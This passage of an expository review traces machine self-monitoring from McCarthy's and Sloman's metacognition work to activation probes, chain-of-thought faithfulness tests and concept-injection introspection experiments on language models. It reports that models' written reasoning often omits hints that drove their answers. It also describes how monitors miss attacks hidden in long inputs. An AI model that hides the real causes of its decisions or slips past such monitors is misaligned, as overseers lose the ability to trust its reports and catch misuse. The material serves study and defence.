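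In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), John McCarthy was more specific about what the records should contain. He considered a program conscious of itself if it had certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. The fraud program might record that it approved a payment from Lisbon because it had inferred that the customer was on holiday. McCarthy also wanted robots to recognise when they couldn't answer a question from memory and had to look elsewhere. With this ability, the fraud program could ask the customer instead of guessing. No program in 1995 had this kind of consciousness, though some had parts of it.

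In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues credit McCarthy as the first to state explicitly that a robot needs a journal of its physical and intellectual events to be conscious of its own thinking. They add that some earlier systems, such as PRODIGY in 1991, already kept such records.

One example in McCarthy's *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004) is a program that could run another program to search for mathematical proofs and look through the intermediate results from time to time. If too many of them were redundant, the first program could restart the search with a rule against results of that form.

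In another example, the program colours a map of the United States with four colours so that no two neighbouring states match. California has only three neighbours, so a colour will always be left for it, and the program can postpone it to the end. With California set aside, Arizona also has only three neighbours left. The program can postpone every state in this way, then colour them in reverse order without undoing a choice. It finds this shortcut by examining its list of tasks before starting on them.

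McCarthy also wrote facts about self-awareness as formulas. A robot might hold the following belief about itself, for every situation *s*:

LowBattery(*s*) → Aware(LowBattery(*s*)).

A robot might believe that it will know whenever its battery is low. If the battery sensor breaks, the robot should replace this belief with its negation, that the battery may be low without its knowing. It would then have a reason to return to its charger early. The same kind of belief would be useful to any monitor whose record has gaps.

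McCarthy expected self-awareness to be useful mainly in programs that run for a long time, rather than those that only compute an answer. Such programs could examine themselves far more fully than people can, because a designer can let a program read every part of the machine's state.

### A layer that can interrupt

Aaron Sloman, who worked with Kennedy on monitors that check one another, was more concerned with how to organise self-examination. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008) describes a mind as many processes running at the same time. Some react directly to events, and others deliberate by comparing possible plans before acting. A further layer, called meta-management, monitors these processes and can change what they do.

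Sloman argues for a separate layer mainly because it keeps the others simple. Suppose the fraud program has one method for card payments and another for transfers between companies. Without a supervising layer, each method would have to keep checking whether it was still the right one and, if not, choose which should take over. The supervising layer handles those decisions, so each method only has to do its own job. It can also improve one method without disturbing the rest, or build a new one by copying and editing an old one.

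Some situations require a response before deliberation can finish, so Sloman adds an alarm mechanism that is always on and can interrupt or redirect many other processes at once. If 1,000 payments to the same new account arrived within a second, the alarm could freeze them all while the fraud program was still checking the first. To be fast enough, the alarm has to match rough patterns instead of reasoning, so it will sometimes miss an emergency or raise a false alarm. One task of meta-management is to decide when alarms may interrupt, for example by raising the threshold during a holiday sale.

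Early AI programs couldn't work this way because computers were too slow. As Sloman points out, a robot that needs 20 minutes to find the rim of a teacup in an image can't perceive and act at the same time.

### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

In April 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA held a workshop on self-aware computer systems. In *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri distinguish three abilities that people often treat as one. The examples in the last column apply these abilities to the fraud program.

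| Ability | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Monitors and evaluates its internal processes, and intervenes in them | It stops a search that has gone on too long |
| Self-explanation | Recounts and justifies its actions and inferences | It reports that it approved a payment because it had inferred a holiday |
| Explicit self-awareness | Uses a full model of itself in its general reasoning | It concludes that its holiday rule has often misled it, and asks the customer |

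Self-monitoring does not require general reasoning. Amir and colleagues give operating systems and insects as examples. They also sketch a processor with many cores that keeps a fading memory of where heat and errors have occurred. This memory spreads to neighbouring parts of the chip, as heat does, so the system sends less work to the whole area. Such a processor would avoid many errors without any concept of itself.

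The workshop focused on explicit self-awareness, but Amir and colleagues state that a system can be adaptive and robust without it. Many researchers expected that greater robustness would eventually require it, though the systems Amir and colleagues describe had only taken first steps toward it. CASSIE, from the State University of New York at Buffalo, had a symbol for itself and could report its past actions in the right tense. KRAKEN, from the company Cycorp, asked people questions to build a store of knowledge. Early versions did not represent why they were asking, so they couldn't choose the most useful question or detect that they were annoying the user. Cycorp responded by having KRAKEN record the whole conversation in a form it could reason about.

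### The metacognitive loop

The best-measured of these early systems came from a group at the University of Maryland. Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement*, proposed what they call the metacognitive loop as a remedy for brittleness, the tendency of AI programs to fail when something unexpected happens. It has three steps:

1. **Note** that something has gone differently from what the system expected.
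2. **Assess** how serious the problem is and what the options are.
3. **Guide** one of the options into place, and keep monitoring.

Most systems lack the first step, which is noticing that something has gone wrong. Schmill, Oates and colleagues observe in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* that people often notice an automated system has stopped doing its job while the system carries on. Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) describe an example in *The metacognitive loop I*. A driverless vehicle ran into a fence its sensors couldn't detect and kept trying to drive forward until its operators shut it down to save the motors. Checking the simple expectation that driving forward would change its position would have exposed the problem, even if the vehicle could never have worked out that there was a fence.

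Anderson and colleagues argue that a system should monitor its own performance more than the world around it. The world is vast, and nobody can say in advance which changes will matter, but the system is small by comparison, and its designers know how well it should perform. A change in the world that matters will usually lower the system's performance.

#### Contradictions as a warning

The loop's first uses were in programs that reason with logic. In ordinary logic, any statement at all follows from a contradiction, so a program that believes both *P* and not-*P* could end up believing everything. The Maryland group used a system called active logic, in which each step of reasoning takes one unit of time. If *P* and not-*P* are both present at step *i*, the program adds the statement

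Contra(*i*, *P*, not-*P*)

at step *i* + 1. This is a fact about the program's own reasoning, and other rules can respond to it, for instance by setting both beliefs aside until there is more evidence. The rule finds only direct contradictions. No general method can find all the indirect ones, but an indirect contradiction that causes trouble may sooner or later produce a direct one.

The group added this ability to a program that moved trains in response to typed requests. Suppose a user typed "Send the Boston train to New York", and the program sent one of two trains in Boston. If the user replied, "No, send the Boston train to New York", the original program sent the same train again. The new version treated the reply as a sign that it had picked the wrong train, and sent the other one. If there was no other train, it asked for the train's name.

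#### The reinforcement-learning experiment

To measure the loop's value, Anderson and colleagues added it to Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards. The program moved around a grid of 64 squares with a reward in each of two opposite corners. For every square *s* and move *a*, it kept an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward the move would eventually bring. After each move, it updated the estimate to

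*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *r* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new square, and max *Q*(*s*′, *b*) is the estimate for the best move from there. The learning rate α was 0.5, and γ, which makes later rewards count for less, was 0.9.

Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the program finds a reward of 10. The estimate for its last move rises to 5. The next time it reaches the neighbouring square, the estimate for the move that took it there rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The value of the reward spreads backwards until the estimates form a policy, which gives the best move from every square. The program followed its policy 95% of the time and otherwise moved at random, in case there was something better to find.

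After 10,000 moves, Anderson and colleagues changed the rewards without warning and let the program make 10,000 more. They tried 22 changes, with 20 runs of each. They scored the program by dividing its average reward per move by the most a perfect policy could have earned.

They rated the size of each change as

*T*/16 + 3*V*₊ + *V*₋,

where *T* is the number of squares from which the best direction changes, *V*₊ is the number of penalties that become rewards, and *V*₋ is the number of rewards that become penalties. Swapping a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10 changes the best direction everywhere, so it rates 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8. Swapping rewards of 19 and 21 rates 0. A penalty that becomes a reward has the greatest weight because the old policy steers the program away from it, so the program finds out only by chance.

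The simplest version of the loop discarded the policy and started again after three unexpected rewards in a row. A "sensitive" version also counted unusually long waits between rewards and a fall in the average reward. Two others used the same signs but kept the policy and made 80% of moves at random for a while. The "sophisticated" version scored how serious each surprise was. It discarded the policy only if three surprises scored more than seven in total. Otherwise, it explored more for a time.

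| Version | Response to a problem | Average score after the change | Score over the last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple loop | Start again | 0.545 | — |
| Sensitive loop | Start again | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | 80% random moves for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | 80% random moves, falling to 5% over 2,000 moves | 0.526 | 0.66 |
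| Sophisticated loop | Depends on how serious the problem is | 0.567 | — |

The best version improved on standard Q-learning by 7% on average. The simple loop helped most after large changes but did harm after small ones, because it threw away a policy that was still nearly right. The sensitive loop sometimes went through three or four policies in a single run, a mild case of the self-inflicted damage Minsky had warned about. The sophisticated version avoided most of this by matching its response to the problem and waiting 2,000 moves before responding again.

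The ranking also depends on how long the world stays the same. Steady exploration had the worst average but the best score at the end, so it would probably have overtaken the others in a longer test.

Anderson and colleagues give a simple condition for when the loop improves performance. Let *D* be the number of real problems it detects, *V* the average gain from responding to one, *F* the number of false alarms, and *I* the average loss from each. The loop helps if

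*DV* > *FI*.

If a justified restart gains 500 units of reward and a needless one loses 100, the loop is worth having as long as it raises fewer than five false alarms for every real problem. This calculation leaves out the loop's own computing time, which was negligible in the grid world.

The experiment is good evidence that checking expectations can help, but the 7% figure may not carry over to other tasks. The grid was very simple, and Anderson and colleagues designed the sophisticated version after seeing how the earlier ones had done on the same 22 changes. A program with a fixed policy might gain much more, because unlike Q-learning, it wouldn't adapt to a change by itself.

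In the DARPA workshop's terms, all these versions only monitor themselves. They compare rewards and waiting times with expected values, and none examines a chain of reasoning or has a model of itself. The result supports the workshop's statement that robustness doesn't require explicit self-awareness. A later paper, *Toward Domain Neutral Human Level Metacognition*, moves a little closer to reasoning about failures. It describes three structured sets of concepts that help the loop classify a problem and choose a response, and applies them to a simulated vehicle.

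### Morgan's layered system

To learn from its reasoning as well as its results, a program needs a record of that reasoning. In *A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Morgan (2013) describes a program built around such records. The program follows a theory of the mind published in 2006 by Minsky, who was one of the thesis's readers.

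The program controls a simulated gripper that moves blocks on a table. Its two lowest layers react to what happens. Above them, a deliberative layer plans how to move blocks, a reflective layer chooses how the deliberative layer should plan, and a super-reflective layer does the same for the reflective layer.

In Morgan's main example, the goal is to have one block on top of another. The reflective layer has the deliberative layer try the plan it learned most recently, stacking a cube on a pyramid, and the cube slides off. From this one failure, the deliberative layer learns that a cube dropped on a pyramid ends up on the table, and the reflective layer learns that choosing the most recent plan can fail for this kind of goal. On the next attempt, the reflective layer has the deliberative layer start with its oldest plan, stacking a pyramid on a cube, and this works.

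#### How one layer studies another

Each planning layer receives two streams of events from the layer below. One lists every change in that layer's knowledge. The other lists the start and end of every action it takes. The upper layer processes them as follows:

1. The lower layer carries out its plan at close to full speed, and its events go into a buffer.
2. The upper layer applies each change to its own copy of the lower layer's knowledge. The copy can be some way behind the original.
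3. After each change, the upper layer searches the nearby part of the copy for simple patterns, such as "a cube is on a pyramid", and records when each pattern began and ended.
4. When an action ends, the upper layer compares the patterns that held at its start with those that hold now. The difference is the action's effect.
5. If the effect is not what its rules predicted, it adjusts the rules.

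When the gripper drops the cube, the deliberative layer predicts that the pattern "a cube is on a pyramid" will appear, but "a cube is on the table" appears instead. The conditions before the drop become a counterexample for predicting the first pattern and a supporting example for predicting the second.

The copy solves a problem that Minsky had described. If an upper layer studied the original directly, the original would keep changing during the examination unless the layer stopped it. With a copy, the layer can work more slowly, but the copy takes extra memory and the layer may reach its conclusions after the next plan has begun. Morgan reports that the buffers usually stay short because changes come in bursts, but doesn't measure the lag.

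The program also has to avoid recording its own recording. If a process received an event for everything it did, handling that event would create another, and so on forever. Morgan's system lets a process subscribe to other processes' events without receiving its own.

#### What the measurements show

Morgan measured how much work each layer creates. The last column counts the steps needed to interpret one typical plan.

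| Layer | Objects in its knowledge | Patterns that the layer above finds | Steps to interpret a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reactive | 6 | 174 | — |
| Deliberative | 120 | 122 | 3,003 |
| Reflective | 224 | 103 | 170 |
| Super-reflective | 208 | — | 152 |

The reflective and super-reflective layers need about the same number of steps, and the number of patterns falls from one layer to the next. Morgan concludes that each new layer adds a roughly fixed amount of work, so a designer could add as many layers as needed.

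Three planning layers and one blocks world are limited evidence for Morgan's conclusions. Morgan acknowledges that the number of patterns could grow out of control as the program gains experience or as designers add new kinds of pattern. Interpreting a statement also takes more steps when it refers down through several layers. The program took 18 steps to interpret "a cube is on a pyramid", 92 for a statement about a plan that had failed to achieve that goal, and 125 for one about a reflective plan that had failed to prevent such a failure. The program's own planning methods avoid statements of this kind.

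Each pattern can describe only two properties of one object or one relation between two objects. The program therefore can't pursue a stack of three blocks as a single goal, and a person or the reflective layer has to split it into two. Searching for larger patterns quickly becomes impractical, because there is no known fast method for the general problem of finding one network inside another. When the program revises a rule, it also doesn't update the conclusions it has already drawn from the old one, so it has to work through the whole plan again.

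Morgan counts the steps that reflection takes but doesn't measure what matters most, which is whether a program with a reflective layer solves more problems, or solves them sooner, than one without it. In the main example, the deliberative layer would eventually have reached the right plan just by working through its list.

Nolte and colleagues found 36 AI systems that store records of their own reasoning, for purposes such as diagnosing errors and setting new learning goals, but no shared standards or benchmarks for comparing them. Many of the designers had drawn on human psychology instead of building on earlier systems, and so had repeatedly solved the same problems.

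### Does self-examination need special hardware?

According to McCarthy's 2004 notes, a program needs no new hardware to examine itself, only a clock interrupt that starts the examining program from time to time. Interrupts have been standard since the mid-1960s. McCarthy thought programming languages lacked the necessary support. Languages such as C and Java seemed to handle interrupts well when a low-level routine interrupts a program to deliver data, but self-examination requires a higher-level program to interrupt a lower-level one, read its state and change it. McCarthy also thought it would need a Lisp feature that most newer languages had dropped, which lets a program treat other programs as data.

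Sosič, who designed a computer with a second processor for monitoring, held that software alone could never follow a program closely enough in real time.

A program that runs at each clock interrupt to examine another program can read an inference held in memory, but it will probably miss the moment a hardware error occurs. Suppose a core completes 3 billion instructions a second and the clock interrupts it 1,000 times a second. The examiner can then check once every 3 million instructions. If a faulty core turns 420 into 484, it will almost certainly do so between two checks, and the examiner would be running on the same faulty core. But if a fraud-detection program takes 50 milliseconds to judge a payment and keeps an inference about a holiday in memory throughout, the examiner has about 50 chances to read it.

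An interrupt shows only the present state, however. To find out which inference led to which, the examiner also needs the journal that McCarthy called for in 1995, which the program itself has to write. Morgan's system does this in software on ordinary processors, using a new Lisp-like language in which every piece of memory records the process that created it. This is close to what McCarthy had predicted. Tracing every use of memory by a group of processes produced millions of events a second, too many for the software to handle, so Morgan traces only selected objects. Morgan describes the resulting slowdown as a relatively small constant factor but gives no figure.

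Sloman takes a position between the two, arguing that a single processor can switch among many lasting processes, but that some kinds of simultaneous activity, such as continuous control of a moving body, may need special hardware.

A program that examines its own reasoning probably needs only an ordinary processor with a spare core or two, because it executes many instructions for each inference it makes. The reason to build recording hardware is to detect faulty cores and attacks, where the evidence may lie in a single instruction.

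### Is a record the same as understanding?

One objection to self-monitoring is that computers already have records of what they are doing, and these don't give them self-understanding. Bryson (2009), in *crudy cheesy second rate consciousness*, recalls colleagues who defined consciousness as a special kind of self-knowledge, an awareness of what one is thinking. Bryson replies that programs have perfect access to all their internal states, and that a properly set up program can report exactly which instruction it is executing and which values it is using. The access is not quite perfect, because the registers that carry out a check are themselves in use, as Powell pointed out. But an ordinary debugger comes close, and few people would say that a program running under one understands itself.

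Minsky had already conceded that records alone achieve nothing, so the objection doesn't apply to his view. What matters is how much a program can do with its record, which an engineer can test. The fraud program might merely store the inference that the customer was on holiday. It might compare that inference with the purchase in Chicago ten minutes earlier and detect the conflict. Or it might find that the same rule had caused a dozen earlier mistakes, and change the rule. McCarthy suggested a test of this kind, which Amir and colleagues quote. Unlike a fish, a self-aware swimming robot could review how it swam yesterday to swim better tomorrow, take lessons from a more experienced swimmer, and think about how to design a better one.

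By that standard, Morgan's program has a little self-understanding and the grid-world learners have almost none, but only the learners have a measured improvement. A bank that only wants fewer mistakes can therefore start with simple checks on expectations, without defining understanding.

The record may also be wrong. Sloman points out that introspection is a form of perception, and any perception can be mistaken. People sometimes feel that they can't be wrong about how things seem to them, but Sloman compares this to saying that a voltmeter can't be wrong about what voltage it reports. That is true but empty, because the reading may still differ from the actual voltage. Similarly, the fraud program's journal may record "approved because the customer is on holiday" when the decision came from another rule that nobody had instrumented. Morgan's system reduces this risk by producing its records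 automatically as the program runs. Language models are harder to check because they don't store their reasoning as separate, labelled steps.

Self-monitoring also does not show whether a machine has any experience. Nolte and colleagues use the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between what an experience is like and information that can be used in making decisions. A cook who tastes a spicy dish experiences the taste and also learns that the food is spicy, which the cook can use in deciding to add yoghurt. A self-monitoring program has usable information of this sort about itself. Nolte and colleagues explicitly limit their study to such information, and Minsky's remark about machines with more consciousness than people is also a claim about information.

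Sloman suggests that a system able to observe its own intermediate states would account for much of what philosophers say about the felt quality of experience. But Sloman also considers the word "consciousness" too muddled to define an engineering goal or a scientific question. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because the best learner in the grid world would have scored 0.567 whether or not it felt anything when its reward disappeared.

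## Monitoring the internal state of neural networks

Unlike Morgan's program, a language model keeps no journal of labelled steps. Suppose the bank replaces its fraud program with a language model, which also wrongly approves the payment from Lisbon. To find out why, a monitor can read both the reasoning text that many models write before they answer and the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing its output.

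### Two records and what they cost

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, which each layer of the model changes in turn. After the last layer, the model uses the newest token's list to choose the next token, then repeats the process for the one after that.

The text of a judgement with 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes up about 4 kilobytes, but the activations take up far more. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, that is 655,360 bytes per token, or about 655 megabytes for the same judgement.

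A monitor can avoid storing all this by reading each list as the model produces it and then discarding it, as log-based monitors did. Storage is a bigger problem when engineers train the monitor. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues found that the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the memory of Google DeepMind's processors, and that moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive.

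Reading the text takes more computation than reading the activations, because a monitor that understands text has to be a language model. A small model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, by the approximation used in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The simplest activation monitor multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Across all 64 layers of OLMo, that takes 2 × 64 × 5,120 = 655,360 operations per token, about 12,000 times fewer. The monitored model computes the activations anyway, so recording them adds little work.

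Both records are harder to interpret than a processor's log, where "store 484 at address 3000" means exactly what the processor's manual defines it to mean. The reasoning text is in plain English but, as with the fraud program's journal, the stated reason may not have led to the approval. The activations did lead to the approval, but the values that produce them were set during training. Nobody assigned the activations meanings, so no manual explains what the 3,000th number in layer 24 stands for.

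### Does the written reasoning match the computation?

Researchers call reasoning text *faithful* to the extent that its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that this process is hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in what the model does.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning includes the causes of its answer is to plant a hint in the input. Suppose a bank uses a model to check payments for fraud and adds "The branch manager thinks this payment is fine" to the input. If the verdict changes from "fraud" to "approve", and the reasoning mentions a holiday but not the manager, the reasoning has left out a cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct choice came first in every sample question,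 and models followed this pattern when they answered new questions. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models in such tests frequently use a hint without mentioning it.

Researchers can also alter a model's written reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after a researcher removes half the reasoning, the model probably didn't depend on that half. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that models often keep writing long after their answer is determined.

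Other results are more favourable. Models trained to reason at length give more faithful accounts of their reasoning than other models, though not entirely faithful ones, and one comparison behind this finding tested only three of them with a single kind of hint. Written reasoning also tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, so it is probably a better guide to a complicated fraud case than to one the model could decide at once. Models seem to have little control over how they reason in writing. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, reports that they followed instructions about the form of their reasoning in a median of 2.7% of cases, compared with 49% for instructions about their final output.

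*Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, because a model can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor. If the fraud model's reasoning leaves out the Chicago purchase, a monitor that reads only that reasoning can't detect the conflict.

### How a linear probe works

A *probe* is a small program that engineers train to detect one thing in a model's activations. Suppose the bank also has a language model that chats with customers, and wants to know when someone is asking it for help with fraud. It could build a *linear* probe, the simplest kind, as follows:

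1. **Label examples.** Staff collect past conversations and mark each one as harmful (1) or harmless (0).
2. **Record activations.** Engineers run the model on each conversation and save the list of numbers **x** from one or more layers.
3. **Fit the weights.** A training program finds a list of weights **w**, one for each number in **x**, and a constant *b*. It adjusts them until the score *p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*) is close to 1 for harmful examples and close to 0 for harmless ones. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The language model itself doesn't change.
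4. **Set a threshold.** Engineers try the probe on new examples and choose the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably rare.
5. **Score new tokens.** While the model is in service, the probe scores each token and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

For example, suppose each list had only three numbers, the weights were (2, −1, 0.5), *b* was −1 and the threshold was 0.8. A token with activations (1.2, 0.3, 0.8) would give 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.5. Its score would be σ(1.5) = 0.82, so the probe would raise an alarm. A token with activations (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) would give −1.3 and a score of 0.21.

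If two conversations begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training on whole-conversation labels pushes the score for those words towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores, so the aim becomes a high score on at least one token in a harmful conversation and on none in a harmless one. They also average the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm.

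Averaging a probe's scores over too many tokens hides evidence of harm. Suppose 50 harmful tokens with a raw score of 5 sit among 9,950 harmless ones with a raw score of −1. The average over the whole text is −0.97, which looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe that averaged this way, and it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long inputs. Their preferred probe passes the activations through a small neural network, takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, and uses the highest result. It missed only 3% of the attacks.

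### Probes on deployed models

In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Since then, three companies have tested probes on deployed models or built them into model-serving software.

Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models that read the same requests, using both to look for attempted cyberattacks. The table shows some of their results.

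| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary requests | False alarms, legitimate security questions | Missed attacks, short inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
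| Linear probe, averaged over the whole text | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

The weighted error also covers other tests, and it counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Both of the larger Gemini models have a lower weighted error than the probes in Kramár and colleagues' own table, although they write in one place that their probes perform better than language models. The stronger argument for the probe is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into service.

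Anthropic's system also has two stages. Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checked all the traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a language model, and the system combined the two scores. The system flagged 0.05% of requests, some of which may have been harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. A single language model that checked every exchange flagged slightly less, 0.038%, but needed about 40 times as much computation. Nobody knows how many harmful requests in this traffic both systems missed.

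The combination works partly because the two monitors make different mistakes. On a set of attempted attacks, the scores of two text-reading models agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a text-reading model's. This difference is valuable because, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, a second program helps much less when it fails on the same inputs as the first.

At the third company, Reflection AI, Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe with about 350,000 adjustable numbers that carries a memory of earlier tokens forward (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). They trained it on about a million labelled passages from long sessions in which a model used software tools. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. Both monitors were set to flag at most 5%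 of harmless sessions in a calibration set, and the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in the final test.

This comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it learned from labels that a language model had assigned to the passages through a long series of questions, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each passage. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged about 18 and Kimi K3 flagged one, although Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole and the probe checked every token. The text-reading models also did better than the probe on single requests when false alarms had to be rare.

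How much the probe reduces output depends on whether one measures total output or output per GPU. Beam, the monitored model, ran on four GPUs. Running the probe on a fifth reduced total output by only 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users, but reduced output per GPU by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the original four GPUs, output fell by 4.8%, a smaller loss per GPU. In that arrangement, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The system releases each token only after the probe has scored it, so users wait for the check, as the bank's customers do before a payment.

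Probes have two limits that a text-reading model largely avoids. A probe detects only what its labels cover. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is also tied to one version of the monitored model, because an update can change how the model represents information. The bank would have to retest its probe after every update and perhaps retrain it.

### Asking a model what it notices

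Instead of building a monitor, engineers could ask the model about its own state. A model's answer is hard to check, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and it can imitate them without examining anything. In work that first appeared in 2025, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by changing the state of Anthropic's Claude models in a known way:

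1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for many other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and that some trials are controls with no injection.
3. Add the bread numbers to the activations at one layer, without changing the text.
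4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The models Anthropic had released to customers gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

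One control tested whether the injection made the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the number of yes answers didn't rise. Injecting random numbers instead of a concept had an effect only at a much higher strength, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.

In one failure, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean remained calm. If the injection was too strong, the model wrote about the concept without recognising anything odd, or produced nonsense.

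Another experiment suggests that a model can use its earlier activations as a record. Lindsey inserted the irrelevant word "bread" into a model's reply, then asked whether the word was intended. The model normally called it an accident, but if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intended. This is evidence that the model uses its past state to answer, and that someone who alters that state can make its answer wrong.

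### Replications and objections

Other researchers have found similar abilities in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two of the largest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, and also weakened the part of its activations that leads it to refuse requests. The table's figures for the two largest models come from the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent replies.

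| Study | Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | — | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same, with refusal weakened | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

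The result depends heavily on training and wording. Before it was trained to be an assistant, Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. OLMo gained the ability to tell the difference when it was trained on pairs of better and worse replies. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised another model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by first giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

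Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the models can identify the injected concept. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the real concept was. They conclude that the model detects something unusual and then makes up the content. Their controls also show some bias towards answering yes. At one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, although it reported injections more often than that.

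Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In Lindsey's main test, "someone has altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model could pass by detecting only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but included an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X". Two open models that had seemed to pass the original test often labelled these as injections too. When the models could also choose "the prompt was manipulated", they still couldn't separate the two cases reliably. The objection applies most clearly to the open models, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude version that Lindsey tested, and Lindsey had found in a different experiment that Claude could repeat a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over it.

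An alarm that shows only that something is unusual can still help an engineer, as SecureCore's search for improbable behaviour did. But the bank couldn't tell from such an alarm whether a customer had typed something strange or a fault had changed the model's state.

Later work replaced the open question with one that has a definite answer. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked three small models to give the position or answer "none". On average, the models found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. They also reported a position in 11% to 37% of trials without an injection. The study used the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be for randomly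 chosen concepts.

Zou and colleagues then traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. One group affects whether the model reports a change, and the other helps select the position. Switching off the first group's response suppressed the report even when the second group still carried the position. An answer of "none" is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened.

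### A model's own report or a separate monitor?

Rubin and colleagues altered OLMo's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. On the same trials, they applied a linear probe to the activations just before the model answered, so they could compare the model's answers directly with the probe's readings.

| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
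|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

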